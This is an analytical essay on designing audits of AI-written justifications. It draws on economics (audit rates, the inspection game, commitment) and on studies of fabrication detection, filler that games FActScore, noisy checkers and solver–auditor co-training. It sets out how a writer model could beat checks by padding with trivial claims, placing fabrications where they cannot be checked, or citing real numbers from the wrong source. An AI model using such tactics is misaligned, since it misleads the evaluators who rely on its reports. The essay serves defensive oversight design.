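An honest agent with 2 usually loses everything but gets it all back after an audit, so he keeps 0.4 on average. If he reports 1, he keeps 1 when there is no audit and nothing when there is, which also averages 0.4. An agent with 3 keeps 0.8 on average whichever report he makes. Nobody gains by lying, and the principal audits 35 percent of agents. To collect the same average amounts with a single audit rate for everyone, she would have to audit 60 percent, because deterring false reports of the lowest amount takes that rate. The additional audits of higher reports would deter nobody.

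Honest agents never do worse after an audit in these schemes, and sometimes do much better. The principal can charge more when she doesn't audit and less when an audit finds the agent honest, leaving honest agents no worse off on average. This makes the report less attractive to liars, who never receive the refund. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png reached a similar conclusion for agents who dislike risk, finding that the principal should audit some reports at random and reward the agents she finds honest. Border and Sobel did not know whether audits should still become rarer as reported wealth rises when agents dislike risk. *Tight Samurai Accountant* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) narrowed the set of efficient schemes that the principal needs to consider, without reducing the value she can achieve.

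### Setting a different audit rate for each report

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a principal who faces a large population of applicants, for example people seeking a welfare benefit with a limit on savings. Applicants belong to ordered types, and a higher reported type brings a higher payment. The principal chooses an *audit vector*, which is a list of the probabilities of auditing each reported type, and pays a fixed cost for each audit. An applicant of type i who falsely reports type k expects

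pay(k) − (audit probability for k) × pen(k),

while an honest one gets pay(i). Lying therefore doesn't pay if the audit probability for k is at least (pay(k) − pay(i))/pen(k). This is the deterrence condition again, with H for the honest payment, H + g for the higher one and H + g + F for the total that a caught liar gives up.

In one example, half the applicants are low types, who are paid 1, and half are high types, who are paid 2. The penalty for falsely claiming to be a high type is 4, so the principal must audit a quarter of the high reports to deter false claims. Nobody gains by falsely claiming to be a low type, so she can skip the low reports and audit only an eighth of all applicants. Auditing both kinds of report at the same rate would double the number of audits without deterring any more false claims.

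The principal should, however, audit slightly more than a quarter of the high reports. At exactly a quarter, low types are indifferent between lying and honesty, and Das and colleagues assume that indifferent applicants do whatever is worst for her. With the paper's numbers, her payoff is 0.25 at the threshold and almost 1.88 just above it.

Das and colleagues distinguish between *non-adaptive* rules, which fix the audit vector in advance, and *adaptive* rules, which choose it after seeing how many applicants reported each type. Both are report-dependent, because an applicant's own report affects the odds of an audit. They find that when audits have a cost but no fixed limit, the principal gains nothing by adapting to the overall mix of reports, provided that penalties grow no more than proportionally with payments. A fine equal to the payment plus a fixed fee meets this condition. In a large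 population no single applicant can change the mix, so each responds only to the resulting audit probabilities. Any pattern of reports that is stable under an adaptive rule is therefore also stable under some fixed vector.

A hard limit on the number of audits creates a different problem. In the two-type example, if everyone claims to be a high type, the principal must audit more than a quarter of all applicants to make lying unprofitable. If she can't audit that many, universal lying can sustain itself, even though she would need only half as many audits if applicants were honest. An evaluator of AI justifications could face the same problem if she had only enough capacity for normal times and many writers began making the most rewarding claims at once.

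In at least one important case, reports that bring the same reward should have the same audit rate. If the payment is all or nothing and the principal wants to minimise the largest gain from lying, the best rule audits everyone who claims to qualify with the same probability. Das and colleagues leave noisy and partial verification for future work, so the results don't apply directly to the clinic, where the single check is partial, or to Zhang and colleagues' study, where the replacements are noisy.

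### When a check is good news

In peer grading, checks that depend on the report can save work even though each check is noisy. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, consider students who can either read an assignment, which takes effort, or guess which of two grades it should get. A teaching assistant sometimes grades the assignment too. A student earns a reward only if the assistant checks the grade and agrees with it, so students welcome checks.

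In one example, 80 percent of assignments deserve the common grade, and anyone who reads an assignment judges it correctly 90 percent of the time. A student who always reports the common grade without reading will agree with the assistant 74 percent of the time, while one who always reports the rare grade will agree 26 percent of the time. If the assistant is equally likely to check either grade, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort of reading, it must check half of all assignments to make reading worthwhile for students.

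Zarkoob and colleagues' rule instead checks a student who reports the common grade about 10 percent of the time and one who reports the rare grade about 29 percent of the time. Guessing either grade without reading the assignment then earns the same small amount on average, and reading it earns at least as much. With three students per assignment, the assistant has to grade only 18 percent of assignments instead of 50 percent. After grading an assignment to check one student, the assistant sometimes ignores that grade when rewarding the others. Using it every time would raise the average reward for guessing the common grade and increase the total grading needed.

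### When the odds can safely follow the report

These results conflict only when the reporter can avoid a check without giving anything up. Border and Sobel's agent can avoid an audit by reporting more wealth, but then he owes more. The applicant who claims a lower type faces fewer audits but gets a smaller payment. Under Carroll and Egorov's rule, a claim that is less likely to be checked also earns fewer points. Under proportional auditing, however, a model can avoid a check on a factor by rating it zero, and it loses nothing by doing so.

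How an audit rule treats honest reporters also matters. Border and Sobel refund only agents whose reports prove true, and Zarkoob and colleagues reward only students who agree with the assistant. Zhang and colleagues tested a bonus that went to every checked factor with a positive rating, right or wrong, so it made checks attractive to exaggerators as well as honest models.

In the earlier 100-point example, an invented failure rate would earn 20 points and a caught fabrication forfeits everything. If the writer calls the failure rate a minor detail, the reader might reduce its odds of a check to 2 percent. That does no harm if she also reduces its value to 2 points. But if the figure still earns 20 points, the writer averages 98 points by inventing it and only 80 by leaving it out. So the reader should base the odds on how much a claim affects her judgment, not on how the writer labels it.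 If she can't tell how much each claim affects her, equal odds are safer.

The economists' advice applies more directly to her choice of which recommendations to audit. If the writer gains only when the clinic buys something, the writer has no reason to lie in favor of keeping the old monitors, so she can spend her afternoon checking a recommendation to buy instead. Within that recommendation, she can pick one claim at random to trace and, if she has time for another, trace whichever of the rest she doubts most.

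## Padding, uncheckable claims and mistaken checks

The audit rates so far assume that each justification contains ten claims and that the manager can trace any of them and never makes a mistake in doing so. But the writer decides how many claims to make, some claims can't be traced, and checkers make mistakes. Each of these problems makes a given audit rate less of a deterrent.

### Hiding a false claim among true ones

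Suppose the writer adds ten true but trivial claims to its case for the monitor, such as "it displays the pulse" and "it comes with a cuff." Checking one claim at random now catches a single fabrication one time in twenty instead of one in ten. With a penalty of 19, the manager has to audit 40 percent of justifications for a decent monitor, up from 20 percent.

| True filler claims added | Chance that one check finds the fabrication | Audit rate needed, decent monitor | Audit rate needed, poor monitor |
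|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | one in five | one in two |
| 10 | 5% | two in five | every justification |
| 40 | 2% | every justification | no rate suffices |
| 90 | 1% | no rate suffices | no rate suffices |

The writer can add filler with almost no effort. The manager could make one check for every ten claims, which would restore the original odds of catching a fabrication but double her work when the writer doubles the length. She could instead refuse to read more than ten claims. This cap would limit how far the writer can dilute a fabrication, but an honest writer with twelve good reasons would have to leave out two.

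A cap on the number of claims works only if the manager decides what counts as one claim. The writer gains most by spreading its true content over many claims and putting everything it made up in one, so the manager should merge claims that repeat or imply each other. She can also remove any claim that would not affect her decision, however important the writer says it is, and randomly choose which of the remaining claims to check.

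### Scores that filler can raise

Programs that grade long answers have the same weakness. FActScore, a metric from 2023, splits a text into small factual claims and measures the share that a reference source supports. If 80 percent of the claims are supported, one random check has a 20 percent chance of finding an unsupported one. Adding supported filler raises the score and lowers the chance of detection by the same amount.

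In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) exploited this by tuning two language models, Mistral-7B and the much weaker GPT-2, to write biographies that either stated the obvious or kept rephrasing a few easy facts. They then scored the biographies with and without CORE, a filter that selects which claims count.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
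| Mistral, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the filter, GPT-2 scored far better with obvious statements than Mistral did with ordinary biographies. Repetition did not work for GPT-2, perhaps because a model must first produce a true fact before it can repeat it.

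In another test, closer to the clinic's case, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and appended filler from the tuned models. With enough filler, the corrupted biographies outscored the clean ones, though they never did with CORE.

CORE starts from a list of statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists". It discards claims that follow from the list and gives more weight to the remaining claims that are less likely given the list. It then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. "Michael Collins was a pilot" therefore adds nothing to "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission".

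The filter also lowered the scores of some ordinary answers, by 4 points for the biographies and 12 for medical questions. It depends on other language models to judge which claims imply which, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that it stops every trick. A surprising claim can still be irrelevant. For example, the number of pages in the monitor's manual is hard to guess, so stating it would pass a test of informativeness. CORE has an optional relevance test for such cases. The models in these experiments are old, but a better model would not remove the weakness, because it comes from scoring answers by the share of their claims that are supported.

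### Claims that nobody can check

Suppose the writer reports that nurses at another hospital prefer this monitor, and the only basis is a private conversation. If the manager lets such claims influence her but skips them when she audits, no penalty can deter the writer from fabricating them, because it won't be caught. A writer that knows which claims she can't check will make its fabrications among those.

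She could give uncheckable claims no weight, count one as false whenever she draws it, or accept only claims with a source she can open. To compare these policies, suppose that one of the ten claims is uncheckable and would raise the decent monitor's chance of acceptance from 60 to 100 percent. She audits one justification in five, with a penalty of 19.

| How the manager treats the claim | Writer's average payoff if it invents the claim | Writer's average payoff if the claim is true |
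|---|---|---|
| Lets it count and never checks it | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gives it no weight | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Treats it as false if she draws it | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Requires a source she can open | 0.6 | 1.0, less the effort of finding the source |

Under the third policy, she draws the claim 2 percent of the time, and the risk of losing the reward and a further 19 cancels the gain from including it. She can't tell an invented claim from a true one that nobody can prove, so the penalty deters both equally. Honest writers will leave out true claims they can't prove unless those claims add more than 0.4. A writer that doesn't realise a claim is uncheckable may include it even if it adds only 0.2, which lowers the writer's average payoff from 0.6 to about 0.4.

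Only the source requirement affects honest and dishonest writers differently. An honest writer has to find a source for each claim and loses true claims that have none. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study of AI-written research papers, annotators could find no source for 6 of the 256 numbers they labelled. Some of these came from earlier literature, and others were apparently results that the agent had calculated while writing and never saved, so a missing source did not prove fabrication. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that agents insert numbers directly from their result files instead of retyping them, which would make sources easy to supply.

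The manager must penalize a missing source at least as heavily as a false claim. In Ball and Kattwinkel's model of pass-or-fail tests, the agent sees the test and privately decides whether to try. Anyone can fail on purpose, for example by leaving a question blank or withholding a document, and the principal sees only the failure. The principal can't reserve a good outcome for agents who fail, because those who could pass would fail on purpose to get it. In the clinic, if a false claim carries a penalty of 19 but a dead link only voids the claim, a writer with an invented claim will supply a dead link. To spare honest writers whose links have broken, the manager can have software test every link before the draw and return any justification with a dead link for repair, without a penalty.

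### When checks make mistakes

Let s be the chance that a check catches a false claim and a the chance that it wrongly flags a true one. The manager makes one random check with probability q. She then wrongly flags an honest justification with probability qa, so honesty earns

H − qa(H + F).

If one claim is false, an audit can catch it or flag one of the n − 1 true claims by mistake. The chance that an audit flags the justification is therefore

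f = [s + a(n − 1)]/n,

and fabricating earns

H + g − qf(H + g + F).

Honesty must earn at least as much. Since f − a equals (s − a)/n, the requirement becomes

q ≥ g / [(s − a)(H + F)/n + fg].

With s = 1 and a = 0, this reduces to the error-free condition. As long as s exceeds a, a rule that deters the first fabrication also deters any further ones that each add the same gain.

A higher penalty can easily offset missed false claims if checks never flag true ones. For example, if checks catch 90 percent of false claims, raising the penalty from 19 to about 21 restores the original audit rate of 20 percent. In one of Ball and Kattwinkel's examples of such errors, a system checks whether a document matches the one the principal asked for. It has a small probability of missing a mismatch, but an honest agent always passes.

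False alarms are harder to offset. With s = 0.9, a = 0.05 and F = 19, the denominator is 1.666 + 0.054, so q must be about 0.23. That is only slightly more auditing than before, but the honest writer now loses about 0.23 of its 0.6 payoff (0.23 × 0.05 × 19.6).

If checks are never mistaken, a manager who is unsure how much a writer gains from a fabrication can set a very large penalty without hurting honest writers. With mistaken checks, if she keeps auditing 23 percent of justifications and raises the penalty to 39, the honest writer loses 0.46. Above a penalty of about 51, it would do better not to write.

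She could save work by raising the penalty and auditing less often, but honest writers would lose about as much on average. At the lowest audit rate that deters fabrication, their loss approaches ang/(s − a), about 0.24 here, as the penalty grows. The loss also grows with the number of claims, and is 0.45 with twenty claims and a penalty of 19.

### How accurate checkers are

The labels that Alfaqeeh and colleagues collected let us put measured error rates into the formula. Of the 256 numbers, 211 were real claims about results. The annotators traced 158 of these to the right source and judged the other 53 unsupported. The table applies the error rates to the decent monitor with a penalty of 19. It assumes the manager treats a claim as false whenever a checker does not accept it.

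| Checker | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Audit rate needed | Honest writer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0.60 |
| The example above | 90% | 5% | 23% | 0.37 |
| Language model (Claude Opus 5.5) | 64% | 5% | 33% | 0.27 |
| Strict matching program | 87% | 51% | 43% | −3.7 |
| Search for the number anywhere in the files | 6% | 0% | no rate suffices | – |

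The strict program seems good at catching false claims, but it would badly hurt honest writers because it fails to certify half of the true ones. The table understates this failure rate because the sample contained extra claims that the program had certified. Among all claims, it would probably fail to certify about 65 percent of the true ones. These rates come from numbers in research papers and could be quite different for product recommendations.

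A checker's accuracy also depends on the kind of lie. The language model rejected all six numbers that had no source, but it accepted 19 of the 47 that the agent had taken from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A writer trying to get a lie past this checker would therefore do better to use a real number from the wrong place than to invent one, so the manager should set s for the kind of lie that the checker misses most often.

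Accuracy on a few prominent claims can be misleading too. One agent in the study failed only 14 percent of the official judge's criteria for traceable numbers, but the strict program certified only 14 percent of the agent's numbers. The judge applied about 2.4 such criteria per paper, mainly to headline figures. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that this agent reported its headline figures correctly and much of the rest less traceably. The study gives no evidence that the agent was trying to avoid the judge.

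Ball and Kattwinkel compare imperfect tests by how well they discern a given type of agent. One test is *more discerning* than another for that type if the principal can convert its results so that the type passes exactly as often as on the other test and no other type passes more often. She may turn passes into failures or failures into passes at fixed odds, but an original pass must be at least as likely as an original failure to count as a pass. They prove that she can replace the less discerning test with the more discerning one and still achieve every outcome the old test allowed.

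Neither the language model nor the strict program is better at every pass rate for true claims. If the manager randomly rejects enough of the language model's passes to match the program's 49 percent pass rate for true claims, 19 percent of false claims pass, compared with 13 percent for the program. If she instead randomly accepts enough of the program's failures to match the language model's 95 percent, 91 percent of false claims pass, compared with 36 percent for the language model. The language model is therefore much better when every flag carries a heavy penalty, and the strict program is better when the manager only wants a few numbers she can rely on.

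By the same standard, no single claim is the best one to trace. Ball and Kattwinkel note that a principal may need to randomise when different tests deter different lies.

### Honest writers who say less

With one check, the chance of a false alarm is the average across the claims. An honest writer therefore gains nothing by shortening its justification evenly, but it does gain by dropping the claims a checker is most likely to misjudge. Suppose nine true claims each have a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, and a tenth, which rests on a difficult statistical table, has a 32 percent chance. The average is 5 percent with the tenth claim and 2 percent without it. At an audit rate of 23 percent and a penalty of 19, the writer does better to leave out the tenth claim unless including it adds at least 0.14 to the writer's payoff. The manager may then lose the most informative claim in the justification.

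The writer could also keep the difficult claim and add easy ones. Adding ten claims that no checker would misjudge halves the average false-alarm rate, so even honest writers have a reason to pad when checkers make mistakes.

If one flag is enough to reject a justification, checking every claim makes mistaken rejections more likely. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate and independent errors, ten checks would flag about 40 percent of fully honest justifications. Shortening the justification reduces this risk because there are fewer claims to check.

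The manager can avoid most of this harm by penalizing only the flags that a second reader confirms. If the second reader is as accurate as the first (s = 0.9, a = 0.05) and makes independent errors, the combined check catches 81 percent of false claims and flags 0.25 percent of true ones. The audit rate rises from 23 to 25 percent, but the honest writer's loss falls from 0.23 to about 0.01. The second reader has to check only about one honest justification in eighty.

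Running the same program twice would probably not achieve this, because a program can repeat its own mistakes. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, the official judge was a language model that graded each paper four times. All four gradings agreed on 90 percent of the criteria. When a different model graded 30 of the papers, it agreed with the official judge on only 82 percent of criteria, and it passed 12 papers while the official judge passed 6. People make mistakes too. After a review against the labelling rules, two annotators agreed on whether a number was traceable for 47 of 48 claims, but when one of them relabelled 20 earlier claims, three answers to that question changed.

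Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, deal with false alarms by changing the payoffs. Students report their own scores on a home exam, and the teacher can retest some of them. If retests are exact, the teacher gives everyone at least a minimum grade γ and retests a student who reports a higher grade t with probability (t − γ)/(t + ξ), where ξ is the penalty for a false report. This is the deterrence condition with γ as the honest payoff and t − γ as the gain from lying. But if retests are noisy, an honest student who does worse on the retest receives the full penalty.

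Their simplest remedy makes the grade follow the retest gradually. On a scale from 0 to 1, a student who reports r is retested with probability r. The grade is 2 × (retest score) − 3/4 after a retest and r + 1/4 without one. For a student whose true average is t, the expected grade is

1/4 + 2rt − r²,

which is highest when r = t. A student with a true average of 0.8 expects 0.89 by reporting it and 0.85 by reporting 1. Honest students never expect less than they deserve, though a bad retest can still lower an individual grade. In return, the teacher has to retest half of all students if every ability level is equally common, and some expected grades are too high by as much as 0.25.

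This remedy assumes that retest scores are right on average, which may not be true of the checks on a writer's claims. If the writer reported what share of its ten claims were true, and the manager checked them with the language model from the table, a writer with eight true claims would expect about 83 percent to pass, so it would do best to report 83 percent instead of the true 80. Meir and colleagues' method leads agents to predict the check's average result, which is wrong when the checker is biased.

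### True claims that mislead by omission

A writer that makes ten true claims but leaves out a product recall passes every accurate check. A checker that makes mistakes flags this writer only as often as it flags an honest one.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in explanations of automated decisions. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to a person's details that would have changed the decision. In the paper's fictional example, Bob rejects Alice's loan application and tells her that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, and checking it would only confirm it, but she would also have been accepted if she had been male. Bob had said that he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so by his own standard he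 should have given her that one.

An auditor with full access to Bob's procedure might still not catch him. Hinns and colleagues found that the measured quality of valid explanations for the same decision often varies more than deliberate selection would change it. A provider can also choose the standard after seeing the candidates. In one example with five valid explanations, preferring the fewest changes selects one that alters the applicant's gender, while preferring the smallest overall change selects one that doesn't. Both standards are reasonable, so the provider can name whichever suits it. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the procedure in advance instead of relying on detection.

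The clinic's manager can do this by giving every writer the same list of questions, including whether the manufacturer has recalled the device. A writer that wants to hide the recall must then leave the question blank, which she can see, or give a false answer, which a check can catch. The required answers should not count towards the cap on claims, or the writer could blame the cap for leaving one out. A writer can still leave out anything she did not think to ask about.

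## Whether the evaluator will carry out the checks

Suppose the clinic's manager announces that she will trace a claim in one recommendation out of five, with a penalty of 19 for a fabrication. The rule works, and after a year she has traced forty claims without finding a false one. When the next draw calls for a check, she has good reason to think the claim is true and better uses for the afternoon, so she skips it. Nothing goes wrong at first, because the writer produced that justification expecting checks. But if she keeps skipping checks and the writer adapts, for example through further training on scores from evaluators like her, the writer can again gain by inventing a failure rate.

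The earlier calculations assumed that the evaluator can bind herself to the rule, so they avoided the question of whether she will carry out the checks. Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule doesn't need that assumption, but only because the listener in their model checks for free.

### The inspection game

Economists describe this conflict with the *inspection game*, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to check, without seeing each other's choice. The payoffs below follow *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), with the symbols changed to suit the clinic. The evaluator loses c by checking and gains R if she catches a fabrication, where R > c. The writer gains g by fabricating and loses P if caught, where P > g.

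| | Evaluator checks | Evaluator does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Writer fabricates | writer g − P, evaluator R − c | writer g, evaluator 0 |
| Writer is honest | writer 0, evaluator −c | writer 0, evaluator 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the evaluator always checks, the writer does best to be honest, which makes checking a waste. If she never checks, the writer does best to fabricate, which makes checking worthwhile. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise, and each is indifferent between its two options. If the writer fabricates with probability x, a check is worth xR − c to the evaluator, so she is indifferent when

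x = c/R.

If she checks with probability q, fabricating is worth g − qP to the writer, which is indifferent when

q = g/P.

The penalty appears only in the second equation, so a heavier penalty makes the evaluator check less but does not change how often the writer fabricates. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result around 1990, and it is often called the paradox of penalties.

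In the clinic, a check covers one claim in ten, so if a share x of justifications contain a single fabrication, a check finds one with probability x/10. Suppose that missing a fabrication is as bad for the clinic as losing 50 afternoons of the manager's time, and that catching it avoids the whole loss. A check then saves the equivalent of 5x afternoons on average. Since it takes one afternoon, it is worth doing only if at least 20 percent of justifications contain a fabrication. For the writer, P is H + g + F, so the equilibrium audit rate is the one from the deterrence condition. The table uses the decent monitor.

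| Penalty F | Audit rate | Justifications with a fabrication, no commitment | Manager's average loss, no commitment | Manager's average loss, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50% | 20% | 10 afternoons | 0.5 afternoons |
| 19 | 20% | 20% | 10 afternoons | 0.2 afternoons |
| 39 | 10% | 20% | 10 afternoons | 0.1 afternoons |

A manager who can commit to an audit rate checks almost exactly as often as one who can't. By checking only slightly more often, she makes honesty strictly better for the writer, and her only loss is the time she spends on checks. A heavier penalty lets her check less often and still deter all fabrication. A manager who can't commit also spends less time on checks when the penalty is heavier, but she loses an equal amount through the fabrications that those checks would have caught.

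The literature on inspections calls this kind of commitment *leadership*. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes a leader as an inspector who announces a strategy and is bound by it. *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016) considers an inspector who must spread a limited number of inspections over time. The committed inspector uses the same random schedule as the uncommitted one, but commitment leads the inspectee to obey the rules for as long as any inspections remain. According to *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992), under reasonable assumptions, announcing the procedure can also induce legal behaviour when inspections sometimes raise false alarms.

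If the manager can't commit, she can reduce fabrication only by changing her own costs and benefits. With n claims, the equilibrium share of justifications with a fabrication is nc/R. Software that halves the time a check takes would lower this share from 20 to 10 percent. Adding ten filler claims would instead raise it to 40 percent. With more than 50 claims, she would never check, even if every justification contained a fabrication.

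### Whether penalties fail in practice

Rauhut and Junker tested the paradox on 196 people in Leipzig. In each of 30 rounds, half of the participants could steal from one another, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each potential thief had an inspector, who could spend 5 points to check for theft and earned 10 for catching one. The penalty for being caught was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the others. In theory, the higher penalty would cut inspections from 83 to 20 percent and leave thefts at 50 percent.

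In fact the higher penalty reduced both theft and inspection, and it reduced theft more. When the penalty was low, people inspected less and stole more than the theory predicts, and when it was high they did the opposite. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they don't reason as strategically as the equilibrium requires. Penalties may therefore have some effect on an AI system even when the evaluator can't commit, but the size of the effect would depend on how both sides learn.

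In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) simulate citizens and inspectors who act by imitation rather than reasoning, sometimes copying a peer who did better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rates circle around the equilibrium without settling. In smaller ones, chance eventually eliminates one of the two strategies in each group, and a heavy penalty makes crime more likely to disappear. A penalty barely larger than the gain from crime also works well, while crime is most likely to take over when penalties are intermediate.

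When there are far fewer inspectors than citizens, the penalty no longer affects the outcome. Crime dies out if it starts above c/R, the crime rate above which inspectors gain by inspecting. If it starts below that, inspectors stop inspecting, and eventually everyone commits crimes. Inspection can't return, because players can only copy a strategy that somebody still uses. Something similar could happen if a few evaluators judged many copies of a mostly honest AI system, because its good record would lead them to stop checking.

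### Training a solver and an auditor together

The evaluator's checker may itself be a language model that learns from rewards. Agarwal and colleagues study this case with a *solver*, which answers, and an *auditor*, which decides whether to audit the answer. The auditor earns a reward for each catch, pays a cost for every audit, and pays a further false-alarm cost if it audits a sound answer. The two probabilities in the mixed equilibrium are

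share of honest answers = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost)

and

audit probability = gain from misconduct / (reward for a good answer − reward when caught).

Suppose the auditor gains 1 from a catch, loses 0.1 for each audit and loses 0.2 for each false alarm. The solver is then honest 75 percent of the time. If the solver gains 0.4 from misconduct and the gap between its two rewards is 2, the auditor audits 20 percent of answers. Doubling the gap to 4 halves the audit rate to 10 percent, and the solver is still honest only 75 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues present this as the familiar paradox.

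They also point out that learning agents may not settle at this equilibrium. They therefore let a controller change the rewards during training, hoping to keep the pair near a state where the solver behaves well and the auditor rarely has to intervene.

In their experiment, copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, played both roles. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor then wrote one test meant to expose a bug, or abstained. Training ran for 80 rounds, and in each round the controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently led to good results. A correct program that the auditor left alone counted as 1, a caught error as 0.5, an abstention as 0.1, a false alarm as −0.3 and an uncaught error as −1.

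The paper counts every wrong program the solver submits as a hallucination, even if the error is an honest mistake. The table gives hallucinations as a share of all responses to 200 held-out tasks, with eight responses per task.

| Training | Wrong programs submitted |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Solver alone, rewarded only for correct programs | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
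| Solver and auditor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The headline reduction of 52 percent is the drop from 59.8 percent, the best result among the alternatives, to the figure in the last row. The other headline reduction, 32 percent, comes from 400 tasks in LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, where the rate was 84 percent with fixed rewards of 0 or 1 and 56.75 percent with changing rewards.

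Most of the improvement came from abstaining. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to attempt every task, it failed 58 percent of the held-out tasks and 85 percent of those in LiveCodeBench, about as often as the untrained model. But it had learned which tasks to decline. Its forced answers failed on 86 percent of the held-out tasks it would have declined, and on 99 percent of those in LiveCodeBench. Similarly, an audit rule should lead a writer of justifications to leave out claims it can't support.

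But it declined too often on LiveCodeBench. It solved fewer tasks than the model trained with fixed rewards of 0 or 1, and by the paper's own measure of value it did worse than the untrained model. A solver that rarely submits wrong answers can also be nearly useless. In another run, a solver trained without an auditor and given 0.1 for abstaining submitted wrong programs only 1 percent of the time, because it declined almost every task.

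It is hard to say how much the auditor or the controller contributed. Two of the three alternatives in the table gave no reward for abstaining, while the changing rewards always did. The controller also used the eight sets about equally, between 8 and 11 times each. A run that switched between them at random would show whether the controller's choices mattered. Each method had only one main training run, so some of the difference could be luck.

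The run with default rewards shows most directly how auditing can collapse. Partway through training, the auditor was abstaining 99.7 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues say that correct programs had become common enough to make auditing unrewarding. That may be true of the training tasks, but on the held-out tasks the solver was still wrong about 60 percent of the time at the end. Another possible cause is the reward table, which penalized the auditor 2 for an invalid test and 1 for a false alarm, but nothing for abstaining on a faulty program. An auditor that often wrote bad tests could therefore do best by abstaining, even with plenty of bugs to find.

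### When a check is worthwhile even if the writer is honest

In the inspection game, a check is useful only for catching a lie. The manager has a better reason to check if an honest message still leaves her unsure whether to buy. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) analyses such a case, in which the receiver can't commit to a rule or impose a fine. A seller knows which of a product's N attributes are good and always wants to sell. The buyer values the product more when it has more good attributes, and can check one attribute before deciding.

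Ball and Gao describe a *top-k equilibrium*, in which the seller names the k best attributes, breaking ties at random, without saying whether they are good or how they rank. The buyer checks one of the k at random and buys only if it is good. The seller has no reason to name the wrong attributes, because that would make a bad result more likely. A product with few good attributes may have bad ones among its best k, so the buyer learns something from the check even though she trusts the message.

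For example, suppose a monitor has four attributes. The number of good ones is equally likely to be any whole number from zero to four, and each good one is worth 1 to the buyer. The table shows the probability of a sale in each equilibrium and the highest price at which that equilibrium exists.

| What the seller says | Probability of a sale | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Names the best attribute | 80% | 1.67 |
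| Names the best two | 70% | 2 |
| Names the best three | 60% | 2.33 |
| Nothing useful | 50% | 3 |

Naming fewer attributes makes a good result more likely but less impressive. Almost any monitor has one good attribute, so at a high price the buyer would rather test an attribute that the seller didn't name. So the seller has to name more attributes as the price rises.

The message helps the seller only at prices above 1 and up to 2.33. At a price of 1 or less, the buyer is willing to buy regardless of what the check shows. Above 2.33, no equilibrium gives the seller more than silence would. Ball and Gao prove more generally that if none of the top-k equilibria benefits the seller, no other equilibrium does. They also construct similar equilibria for buyers who can check several attributes.

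The buyer never does worse than she would by checking at random, since she can always ignore the message. In the example, she does better if the seller names only the best attribute and the price is below 1.67. At a price of 1.2, she gains 1.04 on average, compared with 0.90 from a random check and 0.80 from buying without checking.

Ball and Gao assume that the one check is free, but in the last comparison she would still make it if it cost up to 0.24. A manager could use the same idea by asking an AI system for the monitor's three strongest attributes and testing one herself. This doesn't protect her against a fabricated list of ten claims, because the seller in the model never has to state a fact.

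The value of a check falls as the evaluator becomes more certain. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) models many receivers who hear the same message but have different costs of checking it. A receiver who thinks a statement is true with probability μ checks it only if her cost is at most μ(1 − μ). If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 25 percent of receivers check when μ is 50 percent, 9 percent when it is 90 percent, and about 1 percent when it is 99 percent. An AI system with a good reputation would therefore face checks only from the few users whose cost of checking is very low.

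Lukyanov and Safaryan also claim that easier checking leads the sender to give vaguer public messages. This claim is doubtful because their proofs are partly sketches and, under their formula, the sender's payoff is highest when the audience is certain of the truth. That would favour full disclosure no matter how hard checking is.

### Making the checks credible

The manager can have software enforce the checks. It could draw the claim as soon as the writer submits the recommendation, and block the purchase order until somebody enters the passage that supports the claim. At a penalty of 19, the checks take her a fifth of an afternoon per recommendation on average, and she can't skip one even when she is busy and confident that the claim is true. The software can't make her read the passage carefully, but requiring the passage instead of a tick in a box makes a careless check easier to notice.

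Agarwal and colleagues propose an automatic random draw to select answers for extra checks in a system with two levels of review. A cheap auditor reads every answer from the solver. A more reliable judge, such as a person, reviews all the answers the auditor flags and a random share ρ of the rest. The draw takes place after the answer and the flag are fixed, and neither the solver nor the auditor can see it. If the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, both can lose reward, so the auditor can't safely leave every answer unflagged.

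The judge's time limits how large ρ can be. If ρ is 5 percent, each unflagged answer the judge reviews has to represent 20 unflagged answers in any estimate of overall quality, which makes the estimate noisy. The penalty still has to be large enough given the resulting chance of detection, and somebody has to make sure the judge does the reviews.

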